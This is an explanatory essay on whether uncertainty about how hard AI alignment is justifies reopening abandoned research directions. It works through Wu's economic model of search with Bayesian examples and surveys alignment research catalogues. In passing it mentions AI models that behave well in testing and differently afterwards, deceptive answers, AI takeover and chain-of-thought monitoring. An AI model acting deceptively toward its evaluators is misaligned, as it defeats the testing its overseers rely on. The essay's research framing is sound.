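# Does uncertainty about how hard alignment is justify returning to abandoned research directions?

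## Why is failure in research hard to interpret?

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that their designers and users intend, even once the systems are more capable than the people supervising them. Researchers have started many lines of alignment work and abandoned a good part of them, usually without showing that the work could not have succeeded. The idea may have been bad, or the problem may be so hard that even a good idea would have failed in the time it got. Only in the second case may the idea deserve another try. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, so people deciding where to put researchers and computing time face the question of whether that uncertainty justifies returning to abandoned directions.

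### What alignment and interpretability researchers try to do

People use "alignment" to mean different things. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), one edition of a yearly catalogue of research programmes, quotes Grietzer and Jha's list of six aims that the word can refer to, including avoiding a takeover by AI agents, making AI systems' reasoning intelligible to people, and getting the systems to solve problems as specified. These aims may differ a lot in difficulty, so "how hard is alignment?" may not have a single answer. Arb Research, which produced the following year's edition, uses the wider term "AI safety" to mean technical work to keep future AI systems from doing large-scale unintended harm.

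Failure in this research is hard to interpret partly because of how engineers build neural networks. A network is a long chain of simple calculations with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers little by little until the outputs are good. People therefore decide how the network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out at the start of their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Interpretability research tries to find out what a network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Mechanistic interpretability, one branch of this research, explains the behaviour by the network's internal parts and how they interact. Its appeal for safety is that it might expose a model that acts well during testing and differently afterwards, which tests of behaviour can miss. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether present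 methods are good enough for that.

The smallest part of a network that researchers usually examine is the neuron, a unit that combines the numbers it receives from other units into one number, its activation. Interpreting a network would be slow but straightforward if each neuron stood for one concept, but many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) mentions a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responds to both cats and cars, though Nick Cammarata argued in 2026 that this neuron detects a single shape common to both.

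The usual explanation for mixed neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping unrelated ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the smallest case, two concepts that share a single number. In this example, the network records one concept as a positive value and the other as a negative value. A decoder that keeps only the positive part recovers the positive concept correctly unless both concepts occur in the same input. If each occurs independently in one input out of a hundred, both occur together in one out of ten thousand. Sharing therefore causes few errors when concepts are rare, but a person who inspects the number finds two concepts in it.

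A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to undo the mixture. It rewrites the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each feature matches one concept. The true features of a trained network are usually unknown, as Shi and colleagues note, so researchers judge an SAE by indirect signs, such as how well a description in words predicts when a feature is active. When an SAE yields a poor account of a model, the tool may be wrong for the job, or the model may be hard to read.

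### Refuted directions and dropped ones

Refuting a research direction means showing that it cannot reach its goal. Researchers who drop a direction stop working on it without having either succeeded or refuted it.

A refutation tends to rule out only some versions of an idea. In the earlier example of two rare concepts that share one number, Shi and colleagues report that every linear decoder, meaning one that only multiplies by constants and adds, leaves at least half of the variation in each concept unexplained. Further work on linear decoders in this case would therefore be wasted. But the result doesn't apply to decoders that can discard negative values, which leave almost none of the variation unexplained when the concepts are rare enough.

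Researchers can abandon far more than a proof rules out. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a study of which functions particular kinds of neural network could and could not represent. Barez and colleagues write that the results contributed to a temporary decline in neural-network research in general. The limits were real for those architectures, but nobody had shown that neural networks in general were a dead end, and today's AI systems descend from that research.

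We can't tell whether a research direction was refuted or merely stopped unless we know why people left it, and in alignment that information is scarce. The first edition of the yearly catalogue, in 2023, opened with the complaint that the field had almost no common knowledge of who was doing what, or of what people had abandoned and why. One of the compilers added that the active programmes had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field. A companion post, *Appendices to the live agendas*, had a "Graveyard" of more than a dozen ideas that seemed to be dead. Several entries have a question mark, and others give a successor or a new name. Debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge their claims, is listed with the remark that it "is now called Critiques and ERO". No entry explains what went wrong. A list like this mixes ideas that failed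 with ideas that were renamed and ideas that nobody happened to be working on that year.

The later editions are better in some respects. In 2024 the compilers separated agendas with no public output that year from those they knew to be inactive, which matters because a lack of output is weak evidence that work has stopped. Anthropic's work on overseeing a model through its written-out reasoning was listed among those with no output. The 2025 edition listed seventeen outputs, from various groups, under "chain of thought monitoring", which is much the same idea.

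The 2024 graveyard consists mostly of organisations and teams, such as the Future of Humanity Institute and the agent-foundations group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and it gives no reasons either. One entry was the name of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had set out to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level. A reader objected that the team had dissolved and its central people had left, but agreed when told that others in the community were still pursuing the agenda. The end of a team, even a well-publicised one, may therefore be no evidence of whether its idea works.

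*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) contains about 800 links, up from about 200 in 2023. Arb Research announced that it also tracks things which "didn't pan out", and for most of the agendas that looked silent or inactive, the compilers asked people involved whether the review had missed any work. The graveyard was still short, with entries such as "Half of FAIR including JEPA" (FAIR is Meta's AI research laboratory, and JEPA one of its model designs), and it still gave no reasons. The compilers don't deserve much blame for this, since they spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information. Agendas are also hard to track because one can span several organisations and a researcher can belong to more than one. But three editions have done little to address the 2023 complaint that nobody records what the field abandoned and why.

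### What one failed year shows

An outsider who does not know the reasons has only the bare fact that a direction did not succeed. Probability theory gives a way to work out how much that fact is worth. The probability that a person gives to a claim before seeing some evidence is the prior, and the probability after seeing it is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them:

posterior = prior × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true) ÷ (overall probability of the evidence)

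Suppose a team spends a year without success on one idea, such as a new kind of SAE meant to find the features behind a model's deceptive answers. The idea is valid if it would eventually succeed given enough effort, and flawed otherwise. Suppose also that half of ideas are valid, that half of problems are hard, and that the two are independent. A valid idea succeeds within a year with probability 0.8 on an easy problem and 0.2 on a hard one.

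| Idea | Problem | Prior | Chance of a failed year | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Easy | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Valid | Hard | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Flawed | Easy | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Flawed | Hard | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The products add up to 0.75, the overall probability of a failed year, and dividing each by 0.75 gives the posterior. The idea is now valid with probability (0.05 + 0.20) ÷ 0.75 = 1/3, down from 1/2. The problem is hard with probability (0.20 + 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.6, up from 0.5. A single failure is therefore evidence that the idea is invalid and that the problem is hard. The numbers are invented, but a failure would still lower the first probability and raise the second with any numbers that make a valid idea more likely to succeed on an easy problem than on a hard one.

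How strongly the failure counts against the idea depends on how hard the problem is, which the team does not know. If the team had been sure that the problem was easy, the probability that the idea is valid would have dropped to 1/6, whereas if it had been sure that the problem was hard, the probability would have dropped only to 4/9, slightly below where it started. The figure of 1/3 lies between these because it takes both possibilities into account.

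The failure also links two beliefs that were independent before. At the outset, whether the idea was valid had no bearing on how likely the problem was to be hard. After the failed year, if the idea is valid, the probability that the problem is hard is 0.20 ÷ 0.25 = 0.8, so someone who still believes in the idea should also think the problem is probably hard. One colleague could conclude from the failure that the idea was poor and another that the problem is hard, and the year's result alone would not show which of them is right.

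Repeated failure with one idea mostly lowers confidence in that idea and is a poor measure of how hard the problem is. If a second year of work fails under the same odds, the probability that the idea is valid falls to about 0.25, while the probability that the problem is hard rises only from 0.6 to 0.61.

The failure also lowers the chance that untried ideas will succeed, because they face the same problem. Before the failure, any idea had a 0.25 chance of succeeding in its first year. Afterwards, the chance is 0.22 for a fresh idea and about 0.11 for the failed idea in its second year. With these numbers, and if finding new ideas takes no time or money, the team should move on. This comparison covers only the next year, so it doesn't settle whether the team should come back after the fresh ideas have had their own failed years.

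### From one failure to a long search

Planning for a long run of failures takes more than a single use of Bayes' rule. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), Nicholas Wu, an economic theorist at Microsoft Research New England, models a searcher who can spend resources on developing new approaches and can divide effort among existing ones. Each approach is valid or flawed, as in the example above, and the difficulty of the problem determines how quickly a valid approach produces a breakthrough. Wu proves that a searcher who does not know the difficulty should alternate between new approaches and ones dropped earlier, whereas a searcher who knows the difficulty never returns to a dropped approach.

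Wu's paper is in economics, and much of it deals with how an investor should reward an entrepreneur who is looking for a solution. It does not discuss alignment, but it uses the example of a computer scientist who wants to build an AI model with some emergent property, such as artificial general intelligence, and does not know which architecture to use or at what scale the property might arise.

Applied to alignment, the result suggests a "difficulty argument": failures elsewhere in the field are signs that the problem is hard, and a hard problem is a reason to renew work on approaches that researchers gave up too early. The argument holds only if alignment research resembles Wu's model closely enough for the proof to apply. It is also easy to credit the argument for returns that happened for other reasons. Researchers may go back to an old direction because they have better tools or more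 computing power, or because someone found a mistake in the original case against it. Those reasons would hold even if everyone knew exactly how hard the problem was.

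## How should a searcher act who does not know how hard the problem is?

In Wu's model, a searcher who does not know how hard the problem is should give every existing approach the same amount of effort before starting a new one, and should raise that amount as more approaches fail. Each increase requires the searcher to go back to dropped approaches and bring them up to the new level. A searcher who knew the difficulty would keep the amount fixed.

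### The model

One searcher works on one problem. Solving it is worth 1, and the first success ends the search. The searcher starts with no approaches and can get a new one at any time at a cost c, which can represent the mental effort of having an idea or the expense of setting up a project. The supply of approaches is unlimited, but the searcher has only one unit of effort per unit of time, to put into one approach or spread over several. If a research team measures time in years, one unit of effort is a year of the whole team's work, and a team that divides a year equally between two approaches gives each half a unit.

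Each new approach is valid with probability p, independently of the others, and otherwise flawed. A valid approach has a constant breakthrough rate λ, so a very small amount of effort succeeds with probability λ times that amount, however much work came before. The probability that a valid approach has not succeeded after K units of effort is therefore e^(−λK). All valid approaches to a problem share the same rate, which is λₑ if the problem is easy and a lower λₕ if it is hard. The searcher initially assigns probability q to the problem being hard and learns only from the lack of success. The one-year success chances of 0.8 and 0.2 in the earlier example correspond to breakthrough rates of about 1.6 and 0.22.

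The searcher also prefers to succeed early. With a discount rate r, a success at time t is worth e^(−rt) today, so at r = 1 a success one unit of time away is worth 0.37. Effort costs nothing apart from the time it takes. Wu assumes that all approaches look equally promising beforehand, and that c is low enough for the first approach to be worth paying for, since otherwise nobody would attempt the problem. One of the paper's examples uses these values:

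| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| c | cost of a new approach | 0.1 |
| p | probability that a new approach is valid | 0.75 |
| q | initial probability that the problem is hard | 0.5 |
| λₑ | breakthrough rate of a valid approach on an easy problem | 2 |
| λₕ | breakthrough rate of a valid approach on a hard problem | 1 |
| r | discount rate | 1 |

### When the searcher knows the difficulty

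If the searcher knows how hard the problem is, there is only one breakthrough rate λ to consider, and the only open question about an approach is whether it is valid. After K units of effort without success, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is:

ν(K) = p·e^(−λK) ÷ (p·e^(−λK) + 1 − p)

This probability falls as the searcher works on the approach, but work on other approaches does not change it. At every moment the searcher must choose between continuing with an approach that looks worse and worse and spending c to start a new one.

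The standard tool for choices like this is the Gittins index, which gives each option a score that depends on that option alone. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain the score as the sure payment that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking the payment and trying the uncertain option.

The introductory example has an open box with a reward of 10 and two closed boxes that cost 1 each to open. The searcher may open both but can keep only one reward. Box A contains 14 with probability 1/2, box B contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. If the searcher could open only one more box, A would be the better choice, with an expected gain of 1 against 0.6 for B. But the order for opening both depends on each box's index, which is the reward a searcher would need to have already for opening the box to just break even. A's index is 12, because an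 even chance of gaining 2 just covers the cost of 1. B's index is 13, because a one-in-five chance of gaining 5 does the same. B has the higher index, so the searcher should open it first, which gives an expected result of 11.4 after costs, against 11.3 for starting with A. Starting with A is worse because half the time the searcher will find the 14 and stop, missing the chance of 18.

Choosing the option with the highest index is the best possible policy if the options are independent and if only the option that the searcher works on changes. With known difficulty, Wu's model meets both conditions. The index of an approach that has had K units of effort is

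λν(K) ÷ (r + λν(K))

where λν(K) is the chance of success per unit of effort, given that the approach may be flawed. The index falls as work goes on without success.

For an approach that the searcher has not yet paid for, the index also has to take account of the cost c and of how long the searcher will stick with the approach. If the searcher plans to give up after T units of effort, the equivalent sure payment is

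[−c + (pλ ÷ (r + λ))·(1 − e^(−(r+λ)T))] ÷ [1 − e^(−rT)·(1 − p + p·e^(−λT))]

The numerator is the expected discounted reward from T units of work, minus the cost. The denominator is the average share of the sure payment that the searcher would lose by working for that long before taking it. The index is the largest value of this ratio across all T. The index never changes, because the searcher can always get another approach on the same terms.

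The searcher should therefore work on an approach until its index falls to the constant index of a new one. This happens when the effort spent reaches the threshold K*, which is the T that maximizes the ratio. With the values in the table, K* is about 0.79 if the searcher knows that the problem is easy. At that point, both the old approach and a new one have an index of about 0.43.

The searcher therefore works on one approach at a time, gives each one exactly K*, and never returns to it. An approach's index does not change after the searcher drops it, and a new approach with the same index is always available. Any further work on the old approach would push its index below that of a new one.

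Wu also proves that the threshold rises with the cost of a new approach and falls with the breakthrough rate. In the example, doubling c to 0.2 raises the threshold for an easy problem from 0.79 to about 1.15, because persisting with approaches already started becomes more attractive. For a problem known to be hard, with a breakthrough rate of 1 instead of 2, the threshold is about 1.53, because a lack of early success is weaker evidence against an approach when even a valid one would take longer to succeed.

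As a searcher becomes more impatient, the time spent on each approach first falls and then rises. A very patient searcher gains little from succeeding earlier, so they work on each approach for a long time to avoid incurring c for new ones. A very impatient searcher stays longer again to put off incurring c.

### When the searcher does not know the difficulty

When the difficulty is unknown, the searcher uses a rising sequence of thresholds K₁, K₂, K₃ and so on instead of the single threshold K*. A searcher with n approaches should add another once each has had Kₙ units of effort without success. Until then, all the effort should go to the approach that has had the least, or be split equally if several are tied for least. This is Wu's Theorem 1, and with the values in the table it gives the following schedule, unless a success ends the search earlier.

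| Time | Where the effort goes | Effort per approach at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.06 | Approach 1 | 1.06 |
| 1.06 to 2.12 | Approach 2 | 1.06 each |
| 2.12 to 2.25 | Approaches 1 and 2 equally | About 1.13 each |
| From 2.25 | Approach 3, until it has also had about 1.13 | About 1.13 each |

After that, the searcher works on all three approaches together until they reach K₃, then adds a fourth, and so on. The searcher alternates between working on the newest approach alone and working on all of them.

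The searcher goes back because starting a new approach becomes less attractive. When the searcher drops approach 1 at time 1.06, a second approach seems worth its cost. By time 2.12, the second approach has also gone 1.06 units of effort without success, and the problem looks harder. A third approach would cost the same as the second but would probably take longer to succeed, so it is less worth starting. The probability that approach 1 is valid has also recovered somewhat, because 1.06 units of effort are a weaker test on a hard problem. Both changes favour further work on the approaches that the searcher already has.

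In this example, the searcher returns to approach 1 only briefly, adding about 0.06 units of effort to the initial 1.06 before turning to approach 3. The thresholds keep rising, to about 1.2 with three approaches and 1.5 with ten, but never exceed 1.53, the threshold for a problem the searcher knows to be hard. By the time the searcher wants an eleventh approach, joint work has taken up only about a seventh of the total effort. The theorem shows that the searcher should go back, but most of the effort here still goes to first tries of new approaches.

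A searcher spends longer on a return to an abandoned approach when a hard problem is much harder than an easy one, so the theorem's practical importance depends on the size of that gap. Another of Wu's examples has a cost of 0.2 and a breakthrough rate of 0.25 on a hard problem, with the other values unchanged. Solving the threshold equation gives about 5.3 for K₁ and 7.3 for K₂. After approach 2 fails, the searcher therefore gives approach 1 about two more units of effort, nearly 40 per cent of the effort it first received.

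### Why the Gittins index no longer works

The index method requires that work on one approach leave the others unchanged. Unknown difficulty breaks this requirement. If approach 2 fails, the problem looks harder, which changes the odds that approach 1 is valid and the value of every approach the searcher has not yet tried.

Wu explains that the searcher also can't score each approach by just its chance of being valid and the current probability that the problem is hard, because the value of a new approach depends on how much effort each existing one has had. In the example with the larger gap between easy and hard problems, each time a new approach becomes worth starting, the existing ones look less likely to be valid than they did the time before. The searcher therefore can't use a fixed rule such as "move on when the chance that this approach is valid falls below one in five".

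### How the proof works

Without an index, Wu relies on interchange arguments, swapping two small pieces of work in a plan assumed to be the best and checking whether the result improves. If it does, the plan was not the best.

The first such argument, Lemma 1 in the paper, shows that effort should always go to the approaches that have had the least. Let S(K) = 1 − p + p·e^(−λK) be the probability that an approach is still without success after K units of effort. If two approaches have had a and b units, the probability that both are still without success is

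S(a)·S(b) = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)·(e^(−λa) + e^(−λb)) + p²·e^(−λ(a+b))

For a given total a + b, only the middle term depends on how the searcher divides the effort. It is smallest when a and b are equal, because the curve e^(−λK) drops steeply at first and then flattens out. An even division therefore gives the best chance of success.

Suppose a plan puts some effort into a heavily worked approach today and the same amount into a less worked one later. If the searcher swaps the two, each approach still ends up with the same total effort, and the searcher still adds new approaches on the same dates. In the meantime, though, the effort is more evenly spread and the chance of an early success is higher. The swap helps whether the problem is easy or hard, so the searcher can choose to work on the less worked approach first without any opinion about the difficulty.

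The searcher must still decide when to pay for new approaches. Wu proves by contradiction that each threshold must be higher than the one before it (Lemma 2). If one threshold in the best plan were no higher than its predecessor, then by another round of swaps, no later threshold could be higher than its predecessor either. The searcher would then leave each new approach before it had overtaken the older ones, and by Lemma 1 would never go back to any approach. But when the searcher can't go back, the best time to spend on each approach increases with the probability that the problem is hard. Every failure raises that probability, so the thresholds would have to rise, which contradicts the assumption.

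The exact thresholds come from one more swap. Suppose that several approaches have each had K units of effort. The searcher can spend one more moment on them and then give a new approach K units, or do the two things in the opposite order. Both orders lead to the same totals. If the difficulty were known, the advantage of doing the old work first would be, per unit of effort,

φ(K) = λν(K)·[1 − e^(−rK)·S(K)] − [r + λν(K)]·V(K)

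Here V(K) = −c + (pλ ÷ (r + λ))·(1 − e^(−(r+λ)K)) is the expected net gain from starting a new approach and giving it K units of effort. The first part of φ is the benefit of doing the old work now rather than later, when any success would be worth less because of discounting and because the new approach might already have solved the problem. The second part is the loss from delaying the new approach. Its gain arrives later, and the searcher never collects it if the old work succeeds first.

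When φ is positive, the searcher should keep working on the old approaches, and when it is negative, the searcher should pay for a new one. It decreases as K grows and reaches zero exactly at the threshold K* for that difficulty. A searcher who does not know the difficulty has to average the easy and hard versions of φ, and this gives the threshold equation in Theorem 1:

(1 − q)·Sₑ(Kₙ)^n·φₑ(Kₙ) + q·Sₕ(Kₙ)^n·φₕ(Kₙ) = 0

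The subscripts e and h show whether a function uses the breakthrough rate for an easy or a hard problem, and Kₙ is the smallest solution. The factors in front of φₑ and φₕ are proportional to the probabilities that the problem is easy or hard after n approaches have each received Kₙ units of effort and failed. In the example, any K between 0.79 and 1.53 makes φₑ negative and φₕ positive, so the searcher should move on if the problem is easy and keep working if it is hard. The threshold Kₙ lies between these two values. It moves towards 1.53 as more approaches fail, because Sₑ is smaller than Sₕ and each failure therefore reduces the weight on the easy case more than the weight on the hard case.

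### Does the searcher ever run out of patience?

If valid approaches can succeed even on a hard problem, the searcher never stops trying new ones. This holds even when a searcher who knew the problem was hard would not attempt it. In the example with a breakthrough rate of 0.25, an unsure searcher begins and never gives up, even though a single approach to a problem known to be hard has an expected reward of at most 0.15, less than its cost of 0.2.

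This happens because extreme failure stops being evidence about the difficulty. After N approaches have each had K units of effort without success, the probability that the problem is hard is

q·Sₕ(K)^N ÷ (q·Sₕ(K)^N + (1 − q)·Sₑ(K)^N)

As K becomes very large, a valid approach would almost certainly have succeeded even on a hard problem. The searcher concludes that all N approaches are flawed, and a flawed approach fails on easy and hard problems alike. Sₕ and Sₑ both approach 1 − p, so the probability that the problem is hard returns to its initial value q. The searcher was initially willing to try an approach at that probability, and so eventually becomes willing to try one again.

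If a hard problem is impossible (λₕ = 0), further failure only raises the probability that the problem is hard, because Sₕ stays at 1 however much effort the approaches get, while Sₑ keeps falling towards 1 − p. Wu's Theorem 1b shows that in this case the searcher stops after some maximum number of approaches.

For example, suppose that c is 0.05, λₕ is 0 and the other values are those in the table. Once one approach has failed for a very long time, the probability that the problem is easy has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2. A new approach then has an expected reward of 0.2 × 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.1, where the factor 2/3 allows for the wait. This still exceeds c. After two such failures, the probability is about 0.06 and the expected reward about 0.03, so the searcher does not seek a third approach. Instead, the searcher divides effort between the two existing approaches forever, because effort is free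 and has no other use. Both this endless work on old ideas and the endless search for new ones depend on those assumptions, which do not hold for a real research group, because it has salaries to pay and other problems it could work on.

### What is new in the result

Most of the model's ingredients come from earlier work. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) studies people who choose between a safe option and a risky one that may be good or worthless. The paper is mainly about how several experimenters exploit one another's efforts, but a person acting alone in its model tries the risky option until confidence in it falls to a fixed level and then leaves it for good. *Dead Ends* (Sadler, 2017) adds a supply of new ideas, each of which requires a delay instead of a payment. Because the breakthrough rate in that model is known, the searcher quits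 every idea at the same level of confidence, and a new idea is always at least as good as an old one.

Sadler acknowledged that this seems to conflict with experience, since researchers often return to old ideas. *Dead Ends* explains that they usually do so after a new insight, which the model would count as a new idea. On this view, a return does not require uncertainty about how hard the problem is. Wu's theorem adds a reason to return to exactly the same approach, even when the searcher has learned only that other approaches have failed.

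Besides unknown difficulty, a worsening search can make a searcher go back without a new insight. In the model in *Searching for "Arms"* (Fershtman and Pavan, 2024), a person can explore the options at hand or search for more. The person never returns to old options if the search keeps turning up ones that are as good as before or better, but may return if the search gets worse over time. An index still works in this model because the value of searching depends only on the results of earlier searches. In Wu's model, the prospects of a new approach also get worse, but the cause is the failure of existing approaches. An index therefore does not work there, and the proof needs a different method.

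## Do failures elsewhere make a dropped idea worth more?

Failures elsewhere can make a dropped approach more likely to be valid without making further work on it more productive. In Wu's main example, the first approach's expected breakthrough rate falls slightly while the second approach fails. The searcher returns to the first approach because the prospects of new approaches fall much further.

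### How the beliefs change

The schedule above comes from an example in which three quarters of approaches are valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a valid approach has a breakthrough rate of 2 if the problem is easy and 1 if it is hard.

The searcher drops approach 1 after 1.06 units of effort. The probability that a valid approach would not have succeeded by then is e^(−2.12) = 0.12 on an easy problem and e^(−1.06) = 0.35 on a hard one. Bayes' rule gives the posteriors in the first column below.

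| Approach 1 | Problem | Prior | Chance of no success | After approach 1 fails | After approach 2 also fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Easy | 0.375 | 0.12 | 0.106 | 0.082 |
| Valid | Hard | 0.375 | 0.35 | 0.306 | 0.353 |
| Flawed | Easy | 0.125 | 1 | 0.294 | 0.226 |
| Flawed | Hard | 0.125 | 1 | 0.294 | 0.339 |

The last column takes account of approach 2, which also gets 1.06 units of effort without success. Its chance of failing is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.12 = 0.34 if the problem is easy, and 0.51 if it is hard. The searcher multiplies the two easy rows by 0.34 and the two hard rows by 0.51, then rescales so that the four add up to 1. Approach 2's failure affects the estimate of whether approach 1 is valid only indirectly, by moving probability from the easy rows to the hard rows, where approach 1 is more likely to have failed even if it is valid.

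The probability that approach 1 is valid is the sum of the top two rows, which rises from 0.41 to 0.43 when approach 2 fails. Its expected breakthrough rate, the chance of success per unit of further effort, also depends on speed, so the easy row counts double. The rate is 0.212 + 0.306 = 0.518 before approach 2 fails and 0.163 + 0.353 = 0.516 afterwards. For a new approach, the expected rate falls from 0.75 × (2 × 0.40 + 1 × 0.60) = 1.05 to 0.98.

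| Time | What has happened | Problem is hard | Approach 1 is valid | Expected rate, approach 1 | Expected rate, new approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 1.06 | Approach 1 has failed | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.518 | 1.050 |
| 2.12 | Approach 2 has failed too | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.516 | 0.981 |
| 2.25 | Joint work on both has failed | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.489 | 0.981 |
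| 3.38 | Approach 3 has failed | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.490 | 0.921 |

Failures elsewhere can raise approach 1's chance of being valid, but not back to its original 0.75, because a hard problem would only partly explain approach 1's own failure. Even if the searcher became convinced that the problem was hard, that chance would be only 0.51 after approach 1's first 1.06 units.

### Why a likelier idea need not be a better one to work on

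If the problem is hard, approach 1 is more likely to be valid, but a valid approach is slower. After 1.06 units of effort these two effects nearly cancel, so shifting belief from easy to hard barely changes approach 1's expected rate. That rate is 0.53 if the problem is easy (a 26 per cent chance of being valid, times 2) and 0.51 if it is hard (a 51 per cent chance, times 1).

A new approach has no earlier failure that the problem's difficulty could explain, so it is valid with probability 0.75 whether the problem is easy or hard. Its expected rate is 1.5 on an easy problem and 0.75 on a hard one, and growing pessimism about the problem lowers that rate without making the approach more likely to be valid.

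Wu says in a footnote that the old approach's expected rate "always decreases" as effort on another approach fails. That is true at the first return in this example, but not in general. After ln 3 ≈ 1.10 units of effort, approach 1 is valid with probability 1/4 on an easy problem and 1/2 on a hard one, so its expected rate is 0.5 in both cases. With more effort than that, its expected rate is higher on a hard problem, so evidence that the problem is hard raises its overall expected rate. In the last row of the table, the rate rises from 0.489 to 0.490 as approach 3 fails. This increase is small compared with the 0.06 drop in the new approach's rate over the same period.

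The old approach can also gain value if the searcher has to commit to it. If the searcher could only work on approach 1 from time 1.06 onward, the expected discounted reward would be 0.223. If the commitment began at time 2.12, after approach 2 has failed, it would be 0.231. Over a long horizon, a higher chance of eventual success can outweigh slower progress. But the searcher in the model doesn't have to commit, and decides only where the next piece of effort should go.

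### Why the searcher goes back

The searcher sometimes prefers an old approach, even though a new one has nearly twice the expected rate throughout the example, because a new approach carries a cost of 0.1. Trying the old approaches first delays that cost, and avoids it altogether if one of them succeeds.

The threshold equation behind the theorem compares the benefit of first working more on the existing approaches with the loss from delaying a new one. At time 1.06, both are about 0.44 per unit of effort, so the searcher is close to indifferent and starts approach 2. At time 2.12, the benefit of more work on the existing approaches is 0.434 and the loss from delay is 0.419, so the searcher returns to them.

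The benefit of old work has fallen by about 0.004 and the loss from delay by about 0.021, five times as much. If only the benefit had fallen, the searcher would have slightly less reason to go back than before. The rise in approach 1's chance of being valid keeps the benefit of old work from falling as fast as the value of a new start.

The difficulty argument therefore depends on a comparison between old and new approaches. A laboratory that cites failures elsewhere as a reason to reopen a direction has to show that those failures also make its new ideas less promising. The failures are no reason to reopen the direction if the laboratory has a new idea whose prospects don't depend on how hard the old problem is.

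### Which failures are evidence that the problem is hard

Another approach's failure is the best evidence that alignment is hard when that approach got a moderate amount of effort. An approach that got very little effort would probably have failed on any problem, and one that got a great deal probably failed because it was flawed.

In the example, the evidence is strongest at the same 1.10 units, where an approach fails with probability 1/2 on a hard problem and 1/3 on an easy one. One failed approach can therefore multiply the odds that the problem is hard by at most 1.5. The two failures in the example each come very close to this maximum, so together they raise the odds from 1 to about 2.25, or a probability of 0.69. Six such failures would raise the probability to about 0.92.

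If the searcher had instead given up on approach 2 after 4 units, its failure would have raised the probability that the problem is hard only from 0.60 to 0.61. The probability that approach 1 is valid would still round to 0.41. Someone who makes the difficulty argument should therefore count how many different approaches have failed after a fair try, rather than total researcher-years, because most of those years may have gone into one idea.

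### How large the return is

The first return in this example is tiny, about 0.06 units based on the switching times that Wu reports. Solving the threshold equation to more digits gives thresholds of 1.053 and 1.130, so the exact figure is nearer 0.08.

The joint work on approaches 1 and 2 between times 2.12 and 2.25 has about a 6 per cent chance of solving the problem, compared with about 56 per cent for the first spell of work on approach 3. A searcher who started approach 3 at time 2.12 and did the joint work afterwards would lose only about 0.1 per cent of the value of a solution, so a research manager facing these numbers could ignore the theorem in practice.

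The return is small because breakthroughs on a hard problem are only half as frequent as on an easy one. The return is larger if the breakthrough rate on a hard problem is 0.25 instead of 1, which makes breakthroughs one-eighth as frequent as on an easy problem.

| | Hard problem twice as slow | Hard problem eight times as slow |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on approach 1 when the searcher drops it | 1.06 | 1.65 |
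| Effort on approach 1 after the first return | 1.13 | 3.58 |
| Probability that approach 1 is valid, before and after approach 2 fails | 0.41 to 0.43 | 0.51 to 0.60 |
| Expected rate of approach 1, before and after | 0.518 to 0.516 | 0.175 to 0.170 |
| Expected rate of a new approach, before and after | 1.05 to 0.98 | 0.54 to 0.35 |

Approach 1 now gets more effort on the return than it got the first time, for the same reason as before. The old approach's expected rate drops a little, while a new approach's drops by more than a third.

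We can only guess how wide the gap is for alignment, but twofold seems far too narrow. In a 2014 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt argued that we don't know the difficulty of many research problems even to within an order of magnitude. The examples include building a machine superintelligence and writing down a concrete description of human values. "Difficulty" in the essay means the total resources a problem requires, whereas in the model it means how slowly a valid approach succeeds. Still, when we are this uncertain about the resources required, it is hard to defend a narrow range for how slowly a valid approach succeeds.

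In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger compares possible levels of difficulty to the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem, and argues that we have little evidence to rule out the Apollo level. These loose comparisons don't translate into breakthrough rates. Still, anyone who takes both the steam engine and Apollo seriously as possibilities is closer to the right-hand column of the table than to the left-hand one, and should expect returning to abandoned directions to matter more than in the example with a twofold gap.

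### The ceiling on a return

No matter how many approaches fail, the total effort on any one of them stays below the threshold for a problem that the searcher knows to be hard, which is about 1.53 units in the main example. The searcher first drops approach 1 after 1.06 units, so returning to it later can add at most 0.47 units in total.

The ceiling exists because failures elsewhere can, at most, make a searcher certain that the problem is hard. At 1.53 units, a searcher with that certainty would still give approach 1 a 0.39 probability of being valid, but would leave it because a new approach would be worth its cost.

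Suppose that a laboratory put 2 units into a direction before dropping it, leaving it with a 0.19 probability of being valid and an expected rate of 0.21. If enough other approaches then fail, both figures rise towards 0.29. But on a hard problem, an old approach needs an expected rate of about 0.39 to compete with a new one. The difficulty argument therefore doesn't support reopening this direction, even though everything the laboratory has learned since dropping it has been favourable and it may feel that it gave up too early.

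The ceiling depends heavily on how slowly breakthroughs come on a hard problem. With the other values unchanged, it is about 3.4 if the breakthrough rate on a hard problem is 0.5, and about 9.7 if the rate is 0.25. Below a rate of about 0.15, a thirteenth of the rate on an easy problem, there is no ceiling. A searcher who knew the problem was hard would then not start even one approach, so no amount of past effort on an old approach would make a new one the better choice. The thresholds then rise without limit as more approaches fail.

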